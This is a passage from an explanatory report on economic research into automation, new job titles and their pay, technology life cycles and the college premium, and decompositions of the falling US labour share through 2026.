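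However, they warn that their measures are too imprecise to settle the matter. Patent counts can rank occupations by their exposure to automation, but they don't measure how much work each patent replaces. If the typical automation patent replaced more work in the 1990s than in the 1950s, the effect per patent would rise even if the effect of replacing a given amount of work stayed the same. The comparison also measures relative changes between occupations, and the gap between them can grow without total demand for labour falling.

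### Counting people instead of titles

Lin's method assumes that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. But a new title may have few workers at first, and some never have many. In 2026, Autor and colleagues replaced this assumption with direct evidence from people's own descriptions of their jobs. These came from the full American censuses of 1940 and 1950, and from confidential survey answers by about 18 million workers between 2011 and 2023.

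Software matched each worker's own description of their job to the most similar title in the index within the same occupation. If that title was new but the match was poor, the worker counted as doing existing work. By this measure, 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. Under Lin's method, the figure is 32.8 percent.

The two methods disagree most about sales. The table compares them for six of the 12 broad occupation groups:

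| Occupation group | Workers in titles new since 1970, by Lin's method | Workers in titles new since 1970, by direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Transportation | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Managers | 29.8% | 20.9% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers | 32.8% | 18.3% |

Nearly half the titles in sales are new, but few salespeople use them to describe their work. In health services the opposite is true.

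The estimate that 60 percent of workers hold titles introduced since 1940 is therefore probably too high. If Lin's method overstated it by the same proportion, the true figure would be about a third. The error may be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, because workers have had longer to move into them. The direct count may also be somewhat too low, because it treats doubtful matches as existing work.

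Both methods show new work shifting towards higher-paid jobs. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, while in 2011–2023 more than four in ten were professionals or managers. But nearly a tenth of new work was in health services, the second-lowest-paid of the 12 broad groups.

### What new work pays

In 2011–2023, people in new work earned 15.6 log points, or about 17 percent, more a year than people in existing work. Most of this gap disappears when the comparison is between people in the same occupation. Autor and colleagues also estimated the gap separately for titles linked to technology, such as "database administrator", and for all others:

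| Comparison | All new work | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 15.6 | 45.1 | 1.3 |
| Same occupation | 2.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Also similar in education, age, sex, race and other personal characteristics | 2.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Also in the same industry and county | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

*Pay advantage over existing work, in log points.*

More than four fifths of the raw advantage reflects the fact that new titles are more common in well-paid occupations, such as those of technicians and managers, where people in older titles also earn a lot. With every control, the advantage is about $900 a year on a salary of $50,000. The pattern was similar in 1950, when the raw advantage of 9.0 log points fell to 2.8 within occupations and 1.4 with every control.

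A worker's prospects depend much more on the occupation than on whether the job title is new. A new speciality in a low-paid service occupation usually pays about the same as the rest of that occupation. Among the newest titles, added between 2000 and 2018, those not linked to technology pay about 10 percent less than existing work before any adjustment, while technology-linked titles pay about twice as much as existing work.

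Technology-linked work is also a minority of new work. In 2011–2023, about 6 percent of all workers held new titles linked to technology, while 12 percent held other new titles. The researchers used a language model to classify the titles, and its classifications matched human judgement in 95 of the 100 cases they checked.

The small advantage within occupations can understate how much new tasks add to pay. If a new technology makes a whole occupation more valuable, everybody in it may earn more, including people whose job titles aren't new, and a comparison within the occupation misses this gain. It also misses the gain from moving out of a low-paid occupation into a better-paid one that is growing because of new work. But the raw gap of 15.6 log points is too high an estimate, because it partly reflects occupations that would have been well paid anyway. The true contribution of new tasks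 to pay could lie between the two figures, or outside them if new work also raises pay in occupations with few new titles.

The figures are for annual earnings, so part of the advantage could come from longer hours. Errors in matching could also make the advantage look smaller than it is, because they mix some new work in with the old.

### Is it the work or the worker?

People in new work might have earned more whatever they did. They are younger and better educated than average, and more likely to live in cities. After all controls are applied, someone with a postgraduate degree is 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than someone who stopped at high school. Autor and colleagues can adjust for education but not for talent or ambition. They argue that if talent explains the higher pay, it is puzzling that talented people so often report new job titles. But employers may simply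 prefer their most capable staff for work that nobody has done before.

The researchers linked the records of 1.8 million people who had jobs in both 1940 and 1950. Of those in new work in 1940, 19.0 percent were in new work again in 1950, compared with 7.2 percent of those in existing work. Some had moved to an even newer title. With every control included, people in new work in 1940 were 1.3 percentage points more likely than those in existing work to hold a title from the 1940s in 1950. Among all the linked workers, only 4.9 percent held one.

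People who had been in new work in 1940 also earned more in 1950, even compared with others whose 1950 work was equally new or old:

| Comparison | Advantage of being in new work in 1950 | Advantage of having been in new work in 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Same occupation in 1940 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Also similar personal characteristics, industry and county | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Also the same pay in 1940 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

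*Difference in 1950 annual pay, in log points.*

The lasting advantage is what one would expect if people learn something valuable in new work and keep it. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, presents it as evidence of lasting expertise rather than of better workers getting the jobs. This goes further than the study itself. Autor and colleagues call their interpretation provisional and say they cannot fully account for selection.

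These estimates warrant caution, partly because comparing people with the same pay in 1940 removes differences in ability that already showed in their pay, but not differences in how fast their pay was going to grow. In that comparison, the advantage of past new work is only 0.7 log points and is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The larger advantage of being in new work in 1950 may include gains from changing occupation, because the controls are for occupation in 1940. Pay in the 1950 data is also wrong for roughly a quarter of people, because census staff wrote several numbers in the same space on the forms.

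### New work around wartime factories

During the Second World War, the American government paid for large factories to make military goods. Autor and colleagues used the location of these factories to test whether demand can create new work. They compared counties that received plants worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not, excluding major manufacturing centres and the neighbours of the recipient counties.

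In 1940, before the plants were built, the two groups of counties had almost the same share of workers in new titles. By 1950, the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and 0.61 points higher in their manufacturing industries. Nearly all the extra new work was in technology-linked titles, which pay best.

Some of this work went to existing residents. Workers who had lived in the chosen counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in new work ten years later than similar workers elsewhere. This is helpful evidence on selection, because the government did not choose factory sites based on which local workers were the most talented. It shows that ordinary demand can draw people into new work they would not otherwise have done.

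The plant study doesn't measure what the new work paid. Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum had already found that men born in these counties before the war earned about 2.5 percent more as adults. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that there was far too little extra new work to explain that gain. If it affected 0.4 percent of workers, each would have needed an enormous raise to lift the average by 2.5 percent. Most of the gain probably came from an increase in familiar kinds of well-paid factory jobs.

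### Why the advantage fades

If new work pays well because few people can do it, its advantage should shrink as more people learn. Autor and colleagues compared titles of different ages in the 2011–2023 data:

| When the title entered the index | All new work, every control | Technology-linked, every control | Other, every control | All new work, no controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 18.0 |
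| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 15.1 |
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 14.1 |

*Pay advantage over work that already existed in 1970, in log points.*

With every control included, the newest titles have the largest advantage and the oldest have none. Technology-linked titles start with a larger advantage and lose more of it.

Without controls, the pattern for new work as a whole is slightly reversed, and the oldest titles pay best, because recent titles outside technology are more often in low-paid occupations. Among technology-linked titles, the newest pay most with or without controls. The evidence for fading therefore concerns pay relative to similar workers in the same occupation, and does little to show whether new titles in general are in better-paid occupations than they used to be.

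Even the adjusted figures come from a single period, so they cannot separate the effects of age and cohort. Titles from the 1970s may have paid well when they were new and then lost their advantage (an age effect), or they may never have paid especially well (a cohort effect, tied to the period in which they appeared). Technology-linked and other titles both show the pattern, which favours an age effect, because otherwise both kinds of new work would have had to become better paid for separate reasons. But a general rise in the rewards for new skills would also have affected both, so this test is suggestive at best. Following the pay of the same titles over several decades would be more convincing.

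If the advantage does fade with age, more people may have learned the skill, or employers may need it less. Using an early word processor, for example, was once a scarce skill. Later almost every office worker could do it, and the early machines themselves fell out of use. Wider learning spreads the benefits of new work to more people, while falling demand leaves those who learned the skill worse off. Autor and colleagues cannot tell how much each contributes.

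### Technologies also need fewer graduates as they age

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo found a similar life cycle by following technologies instead of job titles. NBER reports that they traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million American job advertisements. When a technology is new, 57 percent of the jobs that involve it require a college degree, but after 80 years 34 percent do. A technology's share of employment peaks about 35 years after it appears, and by then the share of its jobs that require a degree may already have fallen.

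Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025), in *New Technologies and the College Premium*, an earlier draft of the research, identified technologies by searching patents for two-word phrases that were not in common use before 1930, such as "fiber optic". They kept the phrases that appeared in at least 100 patents and led to a Wikipedia article on a technology. They dated each technology from when patents mentioning it began to multiply, then looked for the same phrases in job advertisements from 2010 to 2023.

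Few advertisements in the data recorded whether a job required a degree, so the researchers used the share of graduates in each occupation in 2010. They counted an advertisement for a judge as 98 percent graduate and one for a paralegal as 45 percent. The fall from 57 to 34 percent therefore reflects a move towards occupations with fewer graduates. This method would not detect any change in education levels within an occupation.

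The job advertisements cover only 14 years, so most of the evidence compares old technologies with new ones, the same difficulty as with job titles. When Hassan and colleagues followed individual technologies over these years, the need for graduates still fell, and it fell faster. This makes it more likely that a technology's age really does affect the need for graduates, though online advertising may also have spread over the same period to jobs that need less education.

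### How the pace of invention could move the college premium

Hassan and colleagues built a model on this life cycle. Graduates learn to use new technologies sooner than other workers, but lose this advantage as the technologies become standardised. In the draft's simplest version,

Graduates' relative pay = (graduate weight ÷ non-graduate weight)^(1/σ) × (graduates ÷ non-graduates)^(−1/σ)

The graduate weight adds up how much each technology in use relies on graduates, counting technologies with larger markets more heavily. The non-graduate weight is calculated the same way for other workers. The elasticity σ measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other and customers can replace one technology's output with another's. This is the same supply-and-demand equation as in the race between technology and education, except that the demand term depends on the age of the technologies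 in use.

A simplified example shows why the pace of invention matters. Suppose every technology lasts two periods and provides the same number of jobs in each. Graduates fill 57 percent of the jobs in the first period and 34 percent in the second.

| New technologies this period | Technologies left from last period | Share of jobs for graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 45.5% |
| 250 | 30 | 54.5% |
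| 250 | 250 | 45.5% |
| 100 | 250 | 40.6% |

Demand for graduates rises when invention speeds up, because a larger share of the technologies in use are new. As those technologies age, demand returns to its old level even if invention stays fast, and it falls below that level when invention slows. If the number of graduates is fixed, their relative pay rises and falls with demand. A fast but steady pace of invention therefore raises everyone's pay but has no lasting effect on the college premium.

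The measured pace of invention followed a similar pattern. About 25 to 30 technologies appeared each year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. With these figures, the model produces a 32 percent rise in the college premium between 1980 and 2010, followed by a flattening. The modeled rise is about as large as the actual one. The 32 percent figure presumably refers to the ratio of graduates' pay to other workers' pay, since the 2025 draft gave the rise as 25 log points, or about 28 percent.

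The model also accounts for differences in how much the college premium rose across places and age groups. Between 1980 and 2005, the premium rose 8.7 log points more in urban areas than in rural ones. New technologies reach large cities first, which would explain 6.2 of those points. The premium also rose more for younger workers than for older ones. Younger workers learn new technologies faster, which would explain about half of that difference. Card and Lemieux had attributed the difference between age groups to slower growth in the number of young graduates, and both explanations could be partly right.

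### How much the pace of invention explains

The model fits the college premium closely, which makes the pace of invention look more important than it was. In the 2025 draft, Hassan and colleagues estimated that demand for graduates had grown by 105 log points since 1980. They attributed only about a quarter of this growth to the pace of invention and the rest to other changes in production that they did not identify. The number of graduates also grew fast, which offset much of the effect of this other demand on the premium. The theory therefore adds to the skill-bias account without replacing it.

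The count of technologies also has problems. The draft's list of the leading new technology in each year dates USB storage devices to 1950 and a type of modern computer memory to 1968, decades before either existed. Such errors probably arise because an old phrase in a patent can lead to a Wikipedia article about something newer. Technologies also reach the fixed threshold of 100 patents more easily when inventors file more patents overall, so part of the surge in the 1980s may reflect increased patenting. Hassan and colleagues found a similar surge when they raised the threshold to 1,000 patents or left out the Wikipedia step. These checks make the general pattern more credible but don't fully rule out increased patenting as a partial explanation.

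The model implies better prospects for people without degrees than the older theory of equipment and skill does. In the older theory, graduates have a permanent advantage in using computers, so cheaper computers permanently raise their relative pay. In this model, their advantage fades as other workers learn and gain access to the jobs. In the 2025 draft, the college premium falls only halfway back to its long-run level by 2080 if the pace of invention doesn't change again.

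### When a new title is not a new task

All the evidence from job titles depends on how well titles reflect what people do, and sometimes only the title changes. In 2000, for example, the index split "ironworker" into several titles, including one for people who work on reinforcing bars, but these people may have been doing the same work as before. Autor and colleagues counted the specific titles from such splits as new work and the leftover general titles as existing work.

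The opposite error, failing to count new tasks done under an old title, is probably more common. Bookkeepers' tasks, for example, changed a great deal after 1980, but their title stayed the same. The number of people in new titles can therefore be a poor guide to how many new tasks have appeared.

Job advertisements offer a way to separate the two. In *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, Koll, Li and Tavares (2026) studied more than 53 million American advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that stated pay. They counted a skill as new if less than 1 percent of all advertisements mentioning it dated from 2010 or 2011. New skills include the data programs Tableau and Power BI. By 2024, about one in ten advertisements asked for at least one new skill.

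They then compared similar jobs, taking account of how many skills each advertisement listed:

| What the advertisement contained | Difference in pay |
|---|---|
| A new title but no new skill | −0.3% |
| A new skill but no new title | +2.2% |
| Both | about +3.6% |

Jobs with new titles offered higher pay only if they also required a new skill. This supports the view that employers pay for scarce abilities rather than novelty, and it suggests that counts of new titles include both jobs with well-paid new tasks and old jobs that were only renamed. The average pay advantage of new titles may therefore understate what new tasks pay. But the advertisements show only what employers offered, and firms may also have wanted workers who were better in ways the text didn't mention.

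New skills also vary in value. The pay premium was about 6 percent in managerial and professional jobs and about 2 percent in clerical and elementary ones, and some kinds of new skill were associated with lower pay. In elementary occupations, the new requirements included specific certificates and basic software such as Google Drive, which are not necessarily scarce skills just because employers have started asking for them.

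### Gaps in the index

The Census Bureau has updated its index more thoroughly in some decades than in others. It added very few titles in 1990 and 2010, and Autor and colleagues believe the reason was administrative priorities, not a lack of new work. Counting new titles by decade would make new work appear to nearly stop in the 1980s, surge in the 1990s and nearly stop again after 2000, so they combined the 1990 titles with those of 2000, and the 2010 titles with those of 2018.

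Uneven updating matters less when comparing occupations within the same period. If clerks missed half the new titles in every occupation, the same occupations would still have the most new titles. Autor and colleagues use this argument to defend their finding that augmenting inventions now produce fewer new titles than they did before 1980. The argument holds only if the clerks were equally thorough across occupations.

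Longer periods don't solve the problem of measuring the pace either. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers were in titles introduced over the previous 20 years. The 18.3 percent in 2011–2023 were in titles introduced over roughly 50 years. Both figures average a little under 4 percent of workers per decade, but the pace could still have changed considerably, because the titles had different lengths of time to gain or lose workers. Titles from the 1970s have had 40 years, while most of the new titles in the 1950 data had existed for less than 20.

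The Bureau also rarely deletes a title, because someone may still report it. The index can therefore show the arrival of new jobs such as "wind turbine technician" but not the disappearance of old ones such as telegraph operator. Researchers need other data to compare the work gained with the work lost. The latest edition these studies use is from 2018, so they cannot count titles that have appeared since.

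## Whether displacement has outpaced new tasks since the late 1980s

In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo used official statistics on what each American industry produces and what it pays its workers to estimate how much work machines had taken over and how much new tasks had added. By their estimates, new tasks made up for nearly all displacement between 1947 and 1987, but only half of it between 1987 and 2017.

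### Splitting up the growth of pay

They took the private sector's wage bill, adjusted it for prices and divided it by the population. They then split its growth into four parts:

Growth in wage bill per person = growth in GDP per person + composition effect + substitution effect + change in task content

Growth in GDP per person represents the productivity effect. If nothing else changed, total pay would grow as fast as output. The composition effect comes from production moving between industries, such as the shift out of farming.

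The substitution effect is the change in the labour share when human work becomes more or less expensive relative to machine work, while people and machines keep the same tasks. For one industry,

Substitution effect = (1 − σ) × (1 − labour share) × change in the relative cost of human work

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution from the task model, again set at 0.8. The change in relative cost is wage growth, minus growth in the cost of renting machines, minus growth in people's productivity relative to machines. Nobody can observe the last term directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that it matched the growth of output per worker, which was 2 percent a year before 1987 and 1.46 percent afterwards.

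Task content is the share of tasks that people do. Its change is whatever the substitution effect leaves unexplained:

Change in task content = percentage change in labour share − substitution effect

Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent over five years, or by 5.1 log points. Meanwhile, wages rise by 20 log points more than machine rental costs, and workers' productivity rises by 7 log points more than that of machines. Adjusted for productivity, labour becomes 13 log points more expensive relative to machines, which should have raised the labour share by 0.2 × 0.4 × 13, or about 1 log point. The share fell instead, so the change in task content is −6.2 log points. If the industry pays 5 percent of all wages, this change lowers the national wage bill by about 0.3 log points.

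The last step gives each change a name. When an industry's task content fell on average over a five-year window, Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the fall as displacement. When it rose, they counted the rise as reinstatement. They then added up the industries, weighting each by its share of all wages:

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.40 | +1.54 | −0.86 |
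| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 | −0.22 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 | −0.12 |
| Composition and substitution (by subtraction) | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| **Wage bill per person** | **+2.50** | **+1.33** | **−1.17** |

### How much of the slowdown came from tasks

Wage-bill growth fell by 1.17 points. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.86 points of that decline, or nearly three quarters, and the shift in task content accounts for 0.34 points, or a little under 30 percent. The wage bill in 2017 would have been about 11 percent higher if new tasks had kept up with displacement after 1987, and about 29 percent higher if productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate.

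Reinstatement weakened by about a quarter but still added roughly 11 percent to the wage bill over the 30 years, while displacement reduced it by about 19 percent.

The two causes of the slowdown may be connected, because new tasks raise productivity and having fewer of them could slow its growth. But automation raises productivity too, so it is odd that growth slowed while automation apparently sped up. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that much recent automation was of the so-so kind. In a later paper, they calculate that displacement of 0.55 percent a year, at a 30 percent saving on each task, could add as little as 0.11 percent a year to total factor productivity. The gain from faster automation could therefore be too small to notice in a general slowdown. By the same arithmetic, most of the slowdown must have had other causes.

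One set of industry statistics ends and another begins in 1987, but there was no particular change in technology then. The shift against labour came mostly after the late 1990s, and the wage bill per person barely grew after 2000.

Displacement was fastest in manufacturing, at about 1.1 percent a year, and the industry's wage bill fell in absolute terms between 1987 and 2017. Displacement reduced the wage bill by a cumulative 33 percent, while the falling relative price of manufactured goods reduced it by 40 percent.

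### When one industry does both

The five-year rule assumes that an industry either automates or adds new tasks within each window, but not both. Acemoglu and Restrepo justify this with their earlier theory, in which wages and machine costs lead an industry to concentrate on one kind of innovation at a time. In practice, industries often do both, as when a bank replaces tellers with machines while hiring people to run its website, and only the net change appears in the labour share.

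The table shows what the method would record for four imaginary industries over five years:

| What happened | True displacement | True reinstatement | Measured displacement | Measured reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Automation and nearly as many new tasks | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Automation and equally many new tasks | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No new technology, but firms raise prices faster than costs | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

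Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their estimates of displacement and reinstatement are both too low if industries automate and add new tasks at the same time. This does not affect their finding that task content, on net, barely moved before 1987 and fell by 0.35 percent a year afterwards. How much of that fall came from faster displacement and how much from weaker reinstatement is much less certain.

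The published numbers fit two different histories equally well, because they exclude displacement and reinstatement that cancel out within an industry. If a further 0.22 percent a year of each cancelled out before 1987, the true rates for that period were 0.70 percent for displacement and 0.69 percent for reinstatement. In that case, displacement did not accelerate after 1987, and reinstatement halved. If instead 0.12 percent a year of each cancelled out after 1987, reinstatement held steady at 0.47 percent a year while displacement rose from 0.48 to 0.82 percent.

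The number of industries matters for the same reason. The earlier estimates use 43 broad industries and the later ones 61 narrower ones. Fewer changes cancel out within narrower industries, so using them tends to raise both measured displacement and measured reinstatement. This could explain some of the apparent acceleration in displacement, but not the fall in reinstatement, because narrower industries would have pushed reinstatement up.

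Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Online Appendix for "Unpacking Skill Bias"* covers the same 44 industries in both periods, leaving out farming, mining and oil. Average displacement by automation rose from 0.43 to 0.55 percent a year, and reinstatement through new tasks fell from 0.49 to 0.35 percent. The fall in reinstatement was slightly larger than the rise in displacement, whereas in the original decomposition it was about half as large.

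The choice of a five-year window matters less. Both effects are larger with yearly changes, because errors in the data also count as displacement in one year and reinstatement in the next. But displacement still rises between the periods, and reinstatement still falls. Other values of σ and other assumptions about productivity also give similar results, since the substitution effect is small whatever the values.

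### Checks against robots and job titles

Task content is a residual, so it needs outside evidence in the same way as the demand for graduates does in the race between technology and education. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared it with three measures of automation and four of new tasks. If the residual reflects what they say it does, it should have fallen more in industries with more automation, and less in industries with more new tasks. All seven measures gave the expected result:

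| Measure | Change in task content where the measure is higher | Variation between industries explained |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of industrial robots, 1993–2014 | More negative | 18% |
| Share of jobs that were routine in 1990 | More negative | 14% |
| Share of firms using automation technology, 1988–1993 (manufacturing only) | More negative | 8% |
| Jobs in occupations with many new titles | More positive | 12% |
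| Jobs in occupations with many "emerging tasks", as workers reported them | More positive | 14% |
| Share of job growth in occupations new to the industry | More positive | 8% |
| Growth in the number of different occupations | More positive | 14% |

An industry with 10 percentage points more routine jobs in 1990 lost about 4 percent more task content over the following three decades. The links for routine jobs and for the number of occupations are no longer statistically significant when the comparison separates manufacturing from other industries. The other four measures that cover the whole private sector remain significant.

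These checks make it hard to dismiss the residual as noise. But no single measure explains as much as a fifth of the differences between industries, so other causes could also be important. The checks also test only the net change in task content, and only after 1987, so they can't confirm that displacement sped up or that the creation of new tasks slowed down.

Other studies offer some support for a change over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite 2018 work by David Autor and Anna Salomons, which found that technological improvements were associated with a falling labour share after 1980 but not before. The patent evidence described earlier also suggests that automation now harms labour demand more than it used to, though the same uncertainty remains about how much work each patent replaces.

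In a different test, Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that people and machines had kept their old tasks. They calculated how much more productive people or machines would have had to become at those tasks to produce the same changes in industries' labour shares. Total productivity growth would have had to be several times what it was. This is a good argument against the older model of production, but it doesn't help to choose between automation and explanations unrelated to technology.

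### Which workers got the new tasks

Whether new tasks lead to better-paid jobs also depends on who does them. In *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared displacement and reinstatement in the 44 industries with changes in the demand for skill, which they measured by the total pay of college workers relative to that of high-school workers. The table gives the change in that ratio that goes with 10 percent more displacement or reinstatement:

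| Log points | 1947–1987, each effect alone | 1947–1987, both together | 1987–2016, each effect alone | 1987–2016, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | +5.0 | +4.7 | +8.0 | +7.6 |
| Reinstatement | −5.9 | −5.5 | +7.1 | +4.8 |

Displacement raised the relative demand for graduates both in the decades after the war and since the late 1980s, presumably because machines mostly took over the work of less educated people. New tasks lowered that demand in the first period, when new work seems to have gone disproportionately to people without degrees and helped to offset the effect of automation on pay gaps. Since the late 1980s, new tasks have also raised the relative demand for graduates.

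There is fairly good evidence that new tasks stopped favouring less educated workers, but only suggestive evidence that they began to favour graduates. Industries with more reinstatement after 1987 often had more displacement as well. When the comparison includes both, the estimate for reinstatement has a standard error of 3.4 log points, which is too large to rule out no effect. In an alternative dataset that counts the self-employed, the standard error drops to 3.2. The evidence of a change between the two periods is stronger because their estimates differ by about 10 log points, more than twice the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent.

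The earlier benefit may not have reached less educated men either. Among men, reinstatement before 1987 was almost unrelated to the demand for skill. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that it was women without degrees who had an advantage in the new tasks. The estimate for women is consistent with this but imprecise.

Displacement explains about 30 percent of the differences between industries in how fast demand for skill grew after 1987. It explains less than a fifth of the national growth in relative demand for graduates, because displacement of 0.55 percent a year would raise that demand by about 0.44 percent a year, out of a total of 2.4 percent. This is consistent with the later estimate that automation produced 80 percent of the rise in the college premium. The premium rose by much less than demand did, because the supply of graduates was growing, and the later estimate includes effects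 that spread from one industry to another.

There is also a theoretical reason to look for displacement. If technology only made graduates better at tasks that less educated people used to do, pay gaps would widen but the labour share would stay the same, because the work would pass from one group of people to another. In the United States, pay gaps have widened and the labour share has fallen. Some income must therefore have moved from workers to owners, although automation is not the only possible cause.

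### Higher prices and bigger firms

A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. Suppose a firm pays $60 in wages and $40 for equipment, and sells its output for $100. If weaker competition lets it charge $110 for the same goods, its labour share drops from 60 to 54.5 percent. The decomposition would show about 9.5 log points of displacement even though no worker's tasks have changed.

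Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup of American firms rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. If technology had not changed, that increase would have cut labour's share of sales by a quarter. This seems far too much, since the national labour share fell by about a tenth. The estimate is also controversial because it leaves much of firms' spending on management and marketing, which has grown, out of the cost of production.

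Acemoglu and Restrepo conceded in 2019 that changing markups would distort their results, and left the problem for later work. They later found that markups explain very little of the variation in pay growth between groups of workers. That finding is less helpful here, because a general rise in markups could lower every group's pay relative to output without changing the gaps between groups.

The labour share can also fall without any firm changing its prices or methods. If two firms each produce $100 of value added, one with a labour share of 70 percent and the other 40 percent, the average is 55 percent. If the second then grows to $150 and the first shrinks to $50, the average falls to 47.5 percent. Autor, David Dorn and colleagues argued in 2020 that something like this had happened in the United States as very productive "superstar" firms took over more of each market. In their data,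 the labour share fell mainly because sales moved towards firms where it was already low, and much less because it fell at the typical firm.

The decomposition's composition effect captures shifts between industries but not between firms in the same industry, so the decomposition would count the rise of superstar firms as displacement. One reply is that these firms may have grown because they automated. Buying robots or writing specialised software has large fixed costs, which a big firm can spread over more sales. The typical firm would then look unchanged, as in Autor and colleagues' data, even though automation caused the shift. But a firm can also be large and productive because of a popular brand or a good distribution network. Researchers need to know which firms automated to tell these explanations apart.

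### Imports and work sent abroad

Chinese imports grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s. Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed to these imports about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In 2013, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin compared industries and estimated that greater exposure to imports could account for 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall in employees' share of income over the previous quarter century.

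Import competition and offshoring can affect an industry's task content differently. When Americans buy Chinese furniture, American furniture makers sell less, but those that survive may make furniture just as before. When an American firm offshores the making of its parts to Mexico, it keeps the design and marketing but gives up labour-intensive tasks, so the industry's task content falls just as if a machine had taken over the work.

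Acemoglu and Restrepo found this difference. Changes in task content were linked to offshoring but not to imports of finished goods from China. Some of the displacement in the decomposition is therefore work that people do in other countries. Controlling for both kinds of trade reduced the estimated effect of robots by about a fifth, from −1.40 to −1.11, but it remained statistically significant. Offshoring and automation mostly affected different industries.

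This is a strong reply to the claim that trade explains everything. Elsby and colleagues assume in their estimate that the pattern across industries shows what imports did to the whole country, but the industries exposed to imports were mostly in manufacturing, where automation was also fastest. Still, showing that robots matter separately from trade does not show how much of the total each caused.

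### What counts as investment, and whose pay counts as profit

Part of the fall may come from changes in national accounting. Suppose the same firm, with $100 of value added and $60 of wages, pays $10 of those wages to researchers. Statisticians used to count the researchers' work as a running cost. They now count it as an asset the firm has made for itself, so value added rises to $110 and the labour share again falls to 54.5 percent. American statisticians began to treat software this way in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised earlier figures to match.

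Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this treatment of intellectual property explains the whole decline in the American labour share. Because the revisions also cover earlier decades, the decline comes from growing investment in software and research rather than a sudden break in the data. The accounts assign all the income from that investment to owners. The growth in investment is real and can include automation. The decomposition can't separate software that replaces invoice clerks, which automates tasks, from research into a new drug, which doesn't, because both count as intellectual property.

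Self-employment also complicates measurement of the labour share, because self-employed people's income is partly pay for their work and partly a return on their business. Elsby and colleagues concluded that about a third of the fall in the official labour share came from the way statisticians make this split. Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition avoids the problem by counting only employees' pay, and their results were similar when they added self-employment income.

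That check doesn't cover owners who work in their own companies. Since the 1980s, American tax law has encouraged many doctors, lawyers and other business owners to use a type of corporation whose profits are taxed as the owner's personal income. These owners can take less salary and more profit for the same work. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this shift from salary to profit accounts for about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 1978. If it also accounted for a third of the net loss of task content, the figure for 1987–2017 would be about 0.23 percent a year instead of 0.35, and displacement would still exceed reinstatement.

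None of these explanations shows that the decomposition is wrong, and they overlap too much to add together. But measured displacement after 1987 was twice measured reinstatement, so if more than half of that displacement came from markups, offshoring and bookkeeping, and all the measured reinstatement came from new tasks, then new tasks kept up with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo later traced 45 percent of the differences between industries to automation technologies. That figure is low enough to keep the question open, but it can't settle it, because a share of the differences is not a share of the total.

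There is good evidence that American industries have paid workers a smaller share of their output since the late 1990s, and that automation is one cause. The most natural reading of the decomposition is that automation outpaced new tasks. This is probably correct for manufacturing, and a plausible estimate for the economy as a whole.

### The labour share in 2026

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total that everyone in the country earns from production, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year is on course to be the first since the figures began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. WSWS (2026) reports a calculation that put their share at about 51 percent in the first quarter and corporate profits at 12.1 percent. A drop of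 more than a point in half a year is large, and revisions to the accounts may explain some of it.

This figure is lower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labour share of 53.0 percent for the same quarter because the two cover different things, and neither measures what the decomposition does:

| Measure | What it covers | Treatment of the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gross domestic income (49.6%) | The whole economy, including government | Their income does not count as pay |
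| Bureau of Labor Statistics labour share (53.0%) | Businesses outside farming | They are credited with a wage |
| Change in task content (−0.35% a year, 1987–2017) | Private industries, after removing shifts between industries and changes in relative costs | Their income does not count as pay |

The first two are levels at one moment, and anything that affects how income is divided affects them. Higher markups, an owner's decision to take profit instead of salary, and a new robot all lower them in the same way. The decomposition removes some of these influences, but it ends in 2017. The record low in 2026 is therefore consistent with further displacement but is not evidence of it.

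Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the Bureau's measure peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Most of the decline therefore came well before the latest fall.

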